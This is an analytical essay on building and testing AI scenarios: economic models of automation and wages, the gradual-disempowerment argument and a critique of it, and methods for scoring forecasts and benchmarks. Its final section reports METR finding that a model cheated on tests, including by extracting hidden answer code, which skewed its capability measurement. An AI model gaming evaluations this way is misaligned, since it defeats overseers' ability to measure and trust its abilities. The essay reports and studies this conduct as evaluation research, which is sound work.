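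Virmajoki and Laakkonen illustrate the importance of context with a thought experiment about atomic weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and chemists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, at the end of a world war, and the weapon later shaped the Cold War. The thought experiment moves the scientific breakthroughs to the early 1930s, during the Great Depression, when extremist movements were growing in many countries. Germany and Japan might then have acquired the bomb while they were preparing to expand. Governments might have fought short nuclear wars in the 1930s, or fear of the bomb might have prevented the Second World War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know which would have happened, but either would have made the century very different, even though the physics was the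 same.

The example also shows why a team can't combine its two sets of scenarios freely. Scientists who had fled the Nazis strengthened Western physics, and the war gave the American government a reason to pay for the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. A government in the depths of the Depression might not have found the money. Moving the bomb to 1935 and leaving the rest of the decade unchanged therefore removes part of what caused it. Similarly, very rapid AI progress fits badly with a world in which investors have just lost their money on AI. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that the two scenarios have to be plausible and consistent together as well as separately.

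The worked example is an AI tool that groups publications by topic and so finds links between distant academic fields. If universities also push for interdisciplinary research, collaboration speeds up, although researchers may come to rely too much on the tool's recommendations. Without that push, few people adopt the tool and little changes.

Neither the AI scenario nor the context scenario implies this last result. It also depends on the assumption that academics take up a tool only if their institution rewards the work it helps with. Under a different assumption, a few curious researchers might use the tool without that reward and start a new field. A team can use the dual approach to see where it needs such assumptions, but it has to find them elsewhere.

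### Acemoglu's small effect

The economist Daron Acemoglu supplies an assumption of this kind for the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise *total factor productivity*, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He assumes that AI works by making particular tasks cheaper. A version of a result called Hulten's theorem then gives

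productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

For example, if a task accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the saving frees 0.5% of the economy's resources to produce something else.

Acemoglu obtains the share in two steps. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives about 4.6%. For the saving, he relies on experiments in which AI tools reduced labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour accounts for slightly more than half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. The result is

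0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year.

GDP would rise by more than the 0.66% gain in productivity, because higher productivity also makes investment more attractive. If workers receive 60% of national income, a standard growth model gives a long-run GDP increase of 0.66 / 0.6 = 1.1%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's published estimate for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

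The formula has only two inputs, so critics can easily see what they would have to change. If employers used AI for all exposed tasks, the productivity gain would be 2.9%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

Raising the share of tasks that AI affects would not be enough to double productivity growth, however. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, and doubling that rate for a decade would require an additional gain of about 21%. With savings of 14.4% per task, AI would fall short of that gain even if it affected every task in the economy. Anyone who expects AI to double productivity growth must therefore expect much larger savings per task, or effects that the formula leaves out.

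*contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important effects of AI. If deep learning helped more scientific fields turn computing power into discoveries, productivity growth could double, but the post says Acemoglu dismisses such possibilities in a single sentence. This objection matters more for longer-term scenarios, because a one-off gain of 0.66% is still 0.66% after fifty years, while raising annual growth from 2% to 2.5% would make the economy 5% larger after ten years and 28% larger after fifty.

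The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes. If AI cut the cost of every task by 90%, the economy could produce ten times as much as before, but the formula would give a gain of only 90%. Acemoglu's method therefore suits his own inputs but would greatly understate the gain in a scenario where AI can do nearly everything.

### Wages on the way to full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all work as very small tasks that never change, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those up to an "automation index" that rises exponentially. The economy needs all the tasks, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

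An invented economy shows what this implies for wages. It has three units of capital (K = 3) and one unit of labour (L = 1), and a unit of either does the same amount of work on an automated task. Let f be the share of tasks that machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, output is

1 / (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L)

for as long as labour is scarcer than capital.

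| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

At 50% automation, three units of capital do half the tasks and one unit of labour does the other half, so labour is the bottleneck and employers pay well for it. At 75%, there is just enough labour for the remaining tasks, and a unit of labour is worth no more than a unit of capital. Wages have fallen by more than half, although a quarter of all tasks still require people. Automating the rest adds nothing to output unless the economy also acquires more capital.

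Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If the invented economy had nine units of capital, the wage at 75% automation would be 4 instead of 1, because labour would again be scarce. But once machines can do everything, the wage returns to 1 however much capital there is.

Whether machines ever reach that point depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests a limit, but some tasks may remain out of reach in practice. Their simulations lead to four scenarios.

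| Scenario | Tasks that people do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No limit on complexity; AI automates a constant fraction of what remains each year | Output and wages keep rising at their historical pace |
| Baseline AGI | Complexity has a limit, which AI reaches within 20 years | Output grows much faster, but wages collapse near full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Complexity has a limit, which AI reaches within 5 years | The same happens sooner, with even faster growth |
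| Early burst | AI automates many tasks soon, but a long tail is hard to automate | Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives growth of about 2% a year in the first scenario and up to about ten times that in the AGI scenarios. Korinek and Suh took the spans of 20 and 5 years from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Because the spans don't come from the economic theory, the claim about what happens to wages could still be right if AGI took 40 years, even though the dates would be wrong.

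The model also shows that rising wages early in the process are compatible with both permanent growth and an eventual collapse, because wages in its invented economy more than double before they fall. A better test is whether the set of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking towards nothing, and whether wages start to lag behind output as this happens.

Institutions can change the result even if AI can do everything. For instance, a society might allow only people to be judges or priests. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising. Two countries with identical AI could therefore have very different wages if one reserved more work for people. Slowing automation could also benefit workers considerably, but a country that did so would give up a growing fraction of its output.

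### Which premises produce the gap

Korinek and Suh's automation index rises whatever happens in the economy. In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, automation depends on how much people invest in computing power. This creates a loop in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for more computing power, and that power automates more tasks. The model limits this loop by making new ideas progressively harder to find, as in Jones's model of innovation, and by imposing extra costs on investors who expand too quickly. Users can change the parameters in an online version, so the model produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

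| | Acemoglu | Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | About 4.6% in ten years | All of them within 5 or 20 years | Depends on computing power and algorithms |
| What sets the pace | What employers find profitable | An index that rises by itself | Investment in computing power |
| Role of new capital | An adjustment to the GDP estimate | Decides whether wages rise or fall before full automation | Pays for further automation |
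| Faster research | Left out | Only in an extension of the model | Included |

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the AGI scenarios comes from the first row. All three models treat the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which machines take over. They differ mainly in how many tasks AI does and how soon, which depends largely on AI's capabilities and costs. Acemoglu based his 4.6% figure on studies that predate current AI agents. If employers found AI profitable for half of all tasks by 2034, that figure would be wrong, although his reasoning about small changes in cost could still be correct.

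The last row matters more over longer periods. Two economists who agreed that AI would do 30% of tasks by 2040 could still disagree greatly about growth if only one of them thought those tasks included most scientific research.

### Gradual disempowerment

These models largely take governments, property and elections for granted. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask how AI might affect these institutions. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in capabilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by AI systems that have deceived people. Their argument can be set out as seven premises and a conclusion.

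1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
3. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, and companies and governments that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
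4. Once these systems need people less, both kinds of human influence will weaken.
5. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as making products addictive, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
6. A loss of influence in one system will spread to the others. AI companies, for instance, can spend their profits on lobbying.
7. Nothing will stop or reverse the process in time.

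*Conclusion:* people will permanently lose the ability to direct resources and influence events, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion depends on a premise about competition and a premise that nothing will stop the process, but neither is among the six core claims they list. They defend the premise about competition at length elsewhere in the paper. They claim only that nothing will stop the process by default, since they think people can still intervene.

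The argument about the state illustrates the mechanism. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens leverage. If a ruler mistreats the people the army recruits from, the army may refuse to protect him. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and so depends less on what its citizens think. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them.

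Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be hard to see in ordinary statistics, since GDP could be growing rapidly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest new measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws.

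The economic part of the argument resembles Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and Kulveit and colleagues adapted from those simulations a chart of wages rising and then collapsing. It therefore shares their central premise that machines will eventually be able to do all valuable tasks. If there were always some valuable tasks that machines could not do, companies and governments would still need people, and the process might stop at a partial loss of influence.

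*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, spreads widely, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The last step happens only if governments don't support people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even with this support, people living on state payments would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would leave the protection of their interests to the political system, which AI is also weakening.

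### Jedlička's critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both accounts, people mostly watch as their influence disappears. Jedlička argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process.

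One missing element is how people interpret events. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Reactions to AI will likewise depend on what people believe it is doing. If a company dismisses workers because of bad management but the public thinks AI was the cause, people will be angry about AI.

Another possible social effect is organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance may grow because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He imagines a conflict between a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a movement of people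 who have lost theirs.

Jedlička also doubts that the effects would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" loss of influence, but Jedlička expects regions to follow different paths.

His main idea is the *social singularity*, a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough. It could happen before the breakthrough or instead of it. For example, warnings about superintelligence might persuade the major powers to ban the largest training runs, and so help prevent superintelligence from being built.

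Jedlička is wrong to say that Kulveit and colleagues use only reinforcing feedback, although their discussion of opposing forces is brief. They discuss resistance, but they expect states to use AI to predict unrest and suppress it before it becomes effective. They also discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms against handing over control, but they worry that these measures sacrifice economic value, so companies will try to evade them and countries that adopt them will fall behind.

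Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist new machines, which Kulveit and colleagues can accept. He needs the examples to show that resistance changes the outcome, but he acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades.

However, the reply about AI-assisted suppression works only if the state automates its security forces before it faces mass opposition. AI might replace accountants and programmers years before it can replace riot police. During those years, many people would have a reason to revolt, and the government would still depend on human officers, who might refuse to act against them. Jedlička's dispute with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore partly about the order of events. If a scenario states when most office workers lose their jobs and when police forces and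 armies stop needing people, readers can check the order it assumes.

Without such details, both accounts are compatible with almost any outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to look prosperous, so years of prosperity wouldn't refute it. Nor would years of calm refute Jedlička's account, since he allows that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before a revolt interrupts it. He admits that he hasn't turned his list of mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism would be decisive.

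### Several paths and their signs

The political scientists Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued in *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000) that this difficulty affects social theory in general. Social theories seldom give point predictions, because people learn and change their behaviour, and because much depends on accidents and the order of events. The paper compares social science to evolutionary biology, which can explain how a species arose but can't predict the next one. It recommends that scenario builders trace several causal paths forward from the present and identify signs that would show which one events are following.

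Suppose that AI becomes able to do most office work more cheaply than people. The theories above suggest at least three paths from there.

| Path | Causal claim | Sign for it | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Investment keeps labour scarce | Most displaced workers soon find work at similar pay | Wages fall for years while output grows rapidly |
| Disempowerment | Governments that need people less respond to them less | Voters lose influence most where taxes on work shrink most | Governments remain equally responsive as those taxes shrink |
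| Backlash | Displaced workers organise while the state still depends on people | Lasting legal limits on the use of AI | Heavy job losses with little organised opposition |

A sign is useful only if it is much more likely on one path than on the others. Strikes are a poor sign of a successful backlash because they would probably also occur on the path to disempowerment. Suppose a wave of strikes has an 80% chance of occurring on the backlash path and a 60% chance on the disempowerment path. Someone who initially thought the two paths equally likely would raise the probability of backlash only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% after seeing the strikes. If lasting legal limits have a 50% chance on the backlash path and a 5% chance on the disempowerment path, seeing them instead would raise the probability of backlash to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

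Bernstein and his co-authors are right about dates and quantities. Acemoglu's calculation gives a point prediction, but a small change in either input changes the result, and a government could alter both with a new law. But a social theory can rule out outcomes without predicting a number. Korinek and Suh's model implies that wages cannot stay high after full automation unless society reserves some jobs for people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that, other things being equal, governments that come to depend less on taxing work will become less responsive than those that don't. Researchers could test that by comparing countries, without knowing when AGI will arrive.

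A team that traces enough paths will have one for every outcome, so it should state what would count against the whole set. All three paths above assume that employers will use AI once it is cheaper than office workers. If most employers still did not use it ten years after it became cheaper, none of the three paths would describe what was happening, and the team would have to start again from a theory of why organisations adopt technology slowly.

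## Turning scenarios into forecasts that can fail

The Government Office for Science expects AI systems to "operate even more autonomously" by 2030, and in its "Take-Off" scenario labour displacement is "widespread". Readers in 2030 could defend both statements almost whatever happens, because new AI systems nearly always work alone for longer than old ones, and people can disagree about how many lost jobs count as widespread. Testing such a scenario requires turning its claims into forecasts before the events happen.

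### From a claim to a forecast

The conversion takes eight steps.

1. *Pick a claim that the scenario depends on.* If the story would end the same way without the claim, its failure would show little about the scenario.
2. *Name an observable*, something that people on both sides could count or measure.
3. *Set a threshold* that separates success from failure.
4. *Name the source* that will report the result.
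5. *Set a date.*
6. *Attach a probability.*
7. *State any conditions.* For example, the forecast might apply only if no war breaks out over Taiwan, in which case nobody scores it if one does.
8. *Fix the resolution rule and list the auxiliary assumptions.* The rule covers what happens if the source disappears or changes its method. Each assumption needs its own check.

The table applies these steps to the two claims above. The probabilities are illustrative.

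| | Capability claim | Social claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | AI will operate more autonomously | Labour displacement is widespread |
| Observable | Unpublished software projects that an AI system completes without human help | American jobs in six white-collar occupations |
| Threshold | At least 20 of 40 projects, each of which took a skilled programmer about a month | At least 10% fewer jobs than in May 2024, and a change at least 10 percentage points worse than in five blue-collar occupations |
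| Source | An independent evaluator that keeps the projects secret | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | May 2030 |
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Condition | Leading AI companies give the evaluator access | The Bureau still publishes comparable figures |
| Resolution rule | Attempts that cheat count as failures, and the AI may not cost more than the programmer did | The Bureau's first published estimate counts, even if it revises the figure later |
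| Auxiliary assumption | Developers have enough computing power for larger training runs | Employers replace staff within about two years of AI becoming cheaper |

The original capability claim runs to 2030, but a result at the end of 2027 would leave policymakers time to act on it. The test is expensive because forty projects of 167 hours each take programmers 6,680 hours, which would cost about $670,000 at $100 an hour. It is also imprecise near the threshold, since a system that completes 45% of such projects on average would pass about three times in ten.

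The employment forecast adapts a question from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The white-collar group consists of financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. These occupations had 4.53 million jobs in May 2024, so the forecast requires a fall to about 4.08 million.

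A fall of that size wouldn't show that AI was responsible, because a recession could also cause it. The forecast therefore compares the white-collar group with construction labourers, electricians, machinery mechanics, welders and maintenance workers. A recession would probably reduce employment in both groups, whereas AI that only does office work should mainly affect the first. If employment falls mainly in the white-collar group, a recession is a much weaker explanation, though other causes are still possible, such as companies moving office work abroad.

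Conditions also affect how to read a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, the two figures imply a probability of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 that it happens by 2050, rather than the 0.5 a reader might infer by overlooking the condition. The estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different experts.

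Each probability also needs the date on which it was given. The same survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so anyone who answered after that had a much easier question.

### Choosing claims that separate rivals

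A precise forecast can still be useless for choosing between worldviews. Suppose worldview A gives an event a probability of 0.8 and worldview B gives it 0.3, and an observer thinks the two worldviews equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the observer's probability for A becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

If it doesn't happen, the probability for A becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

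If the event had a probability of 0.75 under B, its occurrence would have raised the probability of A only to 0.52. The gap between the event's probabilities under A and B therefore matters more than how confident either side is.

A single event rarely provides much evidence for one scenario over another, but several can. If four out of five independent claims like this one come true, the observer's probability for A rises to about 0.94. The claims have to be independent, because five forecasts about the same company's sales would provide little more evidence than one.

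Very unlikely events make poor tests, even when the worldviews differ greatly about them. If A gives an event a 5% chance and B gives it 0.5%, an observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for A would raise it to 0.91 if the event happened. But the observer sees a less than 3% chance of that, and would lower the probability only to 0.49 if the event didn't happen.

People with different theories may also make the same forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that forecasters who agreed about the direction of AI's effects often had very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to let companies greatly increase revenue without hiring more people. Both groups might predict that companies will build many data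 centres next year, so a question about revenue per employee in 2030 would separate them better.

A list of questions can favour the concerns of one worldview. Epoch AI describes a 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". The survey's results are a weaker test of the normal technology view, because that view allows capabilities to rise quickly.

### Scoring the probabilities

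The *Brier score* grades a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the example above, if the event happens, the scores are

A: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

B: (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

If it doesn't happen, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.09. A forecaster who knows nothing about the questions can score 0.25 on each by always answering 0.5, so a set of forecasts with an average score above 0.25 did worse than that forecaster would have.

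Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 for saying so, but 0.20 for claiming the event is certain. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for LEAP's yes-or-no questions. They caution that large prizes for the best forecasters can undo this incentive, because a forecaster who wants to come first may do better by gambling on extreme answers.

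Many scenario claims concern quantities, so LEAP often asks for percentiles. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and gave 9% as the 25th percentile, meaning a one-in-four chance that the result would be lower. The scoring rule for a 25th percentile penalises a guess that is too high three times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. If the result were 5%, the penalty for answering 9% would be 0.75 × 4 = 3 points. If it were 13%, the penalty would be 0.25 × 4 = 1 point.

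### What a failed forecast refutes

A poor score suggests that a probability was bad, but it doesn't show which premise behind it was wrong. Take the theory that AI able to do research will speed up AI progress, provided there is enough computing power. Suppose a team gives the theory a probability of 0.6. It gives faster progress by a stated date a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and there is enough computing power, and 0.2 otherwise. The date passes without faster progress. How far the team should lower its confidence in the theory depends on what it knows about computing power.

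| Was there enough computing power? | Probability of the theory after the failure |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked, but it was 80% likely | 0.31 |
| Nobody checked, and it was 40% likely | 0.49 |
| Someone checked, and there was enough | 0.16 |
| Someone checked, and there was not | 0.60 |

The theory's defenders can rightly blame the shortage in the last case, but not in the third, so only the last failure is not evidence for or against the theory. The check therefore makes the theory more testable than a more exact date would. The team could state in advance how much computing power the largest training run would need, and who would estimate it.

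Listing every possible assumption would make a forecast hard to test. If a forecast depends on five independent assumptions that each have a probability of 0.8, all five will hold only about a third of the time. In the other two thirds, defenders could honestly blame a failed forecast on a false assumption, so the failure would say little about the theory. Better forecasts need few assumptions, preferably ones that are easy to check.

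### One question by both routes

The question of whether AI will take over month-long software projects by the end of 2027 shows how the two routes differ.

The deductive route starts from the time-horizon trend, on which a work-month is 3.8 doublings away from the 12 hours of February 2026. With about 23 months available, each doubling can take at most

23 / 3.8 ≈ 6 months.

The recent doubling time of four months would be fast enough, but the longer-run figure of seven months would not. Suppose the team gives a probability of 0.7 to an average doubling time of six months or less, and 0.85 to the trend applying to its 40 projects. If it expects AI to fail the test whenever either premise is false, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.6, the figure in the earlier table.

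A scenario builder on the dialectical route would ask whether the opposing camps disagree about the test. Kokotajlo's team might agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about it, since both camps expect AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon. But they disagree about how quickly the economy would change afterwards, so a better question is whether, if AI passes the test, American productivity will grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2028 to 2032. Growth of 4% a year would be about twice the long-run average.

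The people who hold each view have to provide a probability for this, because the dialectical route doesn't supply one. In an invented example where Kokotajlo's side says 0.5 and the other side says 0.05, growth of 4% would raise an undecided observer's probability for Kokotajlo's view to 0.91, and slower growth would lower it to 0.34. Both sides would first have to agree that the question represents their views fairly.

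| | Dialectical route | Deductive route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two interpretations of the same result | A measured trend and a theory about its pace |
| Question it leads to | Will productivity growth double after AI passes the test? | Will AI pass the test by the end of 2027? |
| Source of the probability | The people who hold each view | A calculation, with stated uncertainty about its inputs |
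| Main weakness | Holders of a view may refuse to give numbers | Rival theories may predict the same result |
| Likely excuse after a failure | The question misrepresented the view | An auxiliary assumption was false |

The deductive route produces better tests for AI capabilities over the next few years, because researchers measure capabilities repeatedly and a forecast needs relatively few assumptions beyond the theory. A forecast of social effects also needs assumptions about prices, employers, workers and laws, so a failure is harder to interpret. The dialectical route is usually better for social effects, because it can find a question on which informed opponents expect different answers even when no theory gives a reliable number. A team can then use whatever theories it has to check whether the opponents' probabilities are reasonable.

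Finding such questions takes research. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of where experts disagree most about the effects of automating AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. There is no usable source for checking whether that threshold has been met, because AI companies keep the most informative data private and researchers would first have to agree on how to measure half of research.

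### Asking a panel about whole scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts to put numbers on complete scenarios. Murphy and colleagues gave the LEAP panel written descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do reliably at no more than the cost of a human professional, but not how widely people use it. Each covers many abilities, including these three.

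| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI handles about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Novels | AI drafts need heavy rewriting | Publishers could release AI drafts after normal editing | AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | They make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional help | They do so in any American home without help | They do so in any home in the world and can also fix the plumbing |

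In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches reality. The experts predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. Their predictions averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed its wording after this criticism and a similar one from titotal. In the corrected version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid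 scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose Carla is sure that 40% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while Dev thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone will choose it and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 40%, although Carla is certain that the rapid scenario won't win a majority and Dev gives it a 40% chance of winning one. Dev might also answer 0%, the result he thinks most likely. A LEAP report author defended treating the answers as probabilities, arguing that researchers can use a panel's later judgement to settle a question. That defence works for the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick a scenario, if everyone reports the average share they expect, as Dev does when he answers 40%. The institute would have to ask directly for the probability that most of the panel will pick it.

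The post also argues that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. The scenario describes household robots by the end of 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect similar robots until 2032. The LEAP author replied that panelists could choose "slow" as the best match even if progress was slower than described, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level. Because people disagree about AI's current level, the question may also be hard to settle in 2030. By then, AI might match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework, and panelists would have to decide which mattered more.

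Forecasting each row of the table separately would avoid that problem. The software row already contains two usable thresholds, and a test with real freelance jobs could show which of them AI had passed. The panel's overall verdict would still be useful for comparing scenarios, and readers could see which abilities had led to it.

### Benchmarks and definitions that don't last

Benchmarks are convenient sources for forecasts because someone else runs them and publishes the results, but many stop being informative before a forecast comes due. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and most leading models since then have scored in the high 80s. A forecast of which model would score best on MMLU in 2026 would depend on differences of a few percentage points.

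Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons other than improved ability. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

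LEAP's question about FrontierMath shows how a resolution rule can cover such trouble. The main source is Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. If someone changes the existing problems, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody reports scores in the final year because AI has already passed 90%, at least three outside experts will help settle the question. If a model has trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or reject its score. This last provision leaves the institute a lot of discretion, and a stricter rule would set a limit on contamination.

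Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with secret or regularly replaced questions. New questions make memorising harder but may differ in difficulty from the old ones, so a score of 70% could mean something different in 2029. A forecaster can deal with this by having human experts answer the new questions and setting the threshold relative to their score.

Disputed definitions cause similar problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the speed of AI "takeoff" by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. If AI improved enormously inside a laboratory for a year while the economy barely changed, the takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's definition but impossible to classify yet by Christiano's. Christiano's definition is easier to turn into a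 forecast because it implies a specific growth rate, about 19% a year for a doubling in four years.

Even a careful report can define AGI in more than one way. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey report requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A footnote describes it as AI that surpasses "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second.

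Where a term needs judgement, the rule can specify who judges and what they must decide. One LEAP question is whether AI will "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. If a solution's human authors report substantial help from AI, five mathematicians in the field will vote on whether the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. Trying out a question on a few people first also helps, though it doesn't catch every problem. Murphy and colleagues vetted a question about AI in school classrooms, then had to drop it from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

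### Three readings of one model

A forecast can specify a respected source for its resolution and still have no clear answer. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

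| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where its tests are reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Either of the other methods would make it look like a large advance on Opus 4.6.

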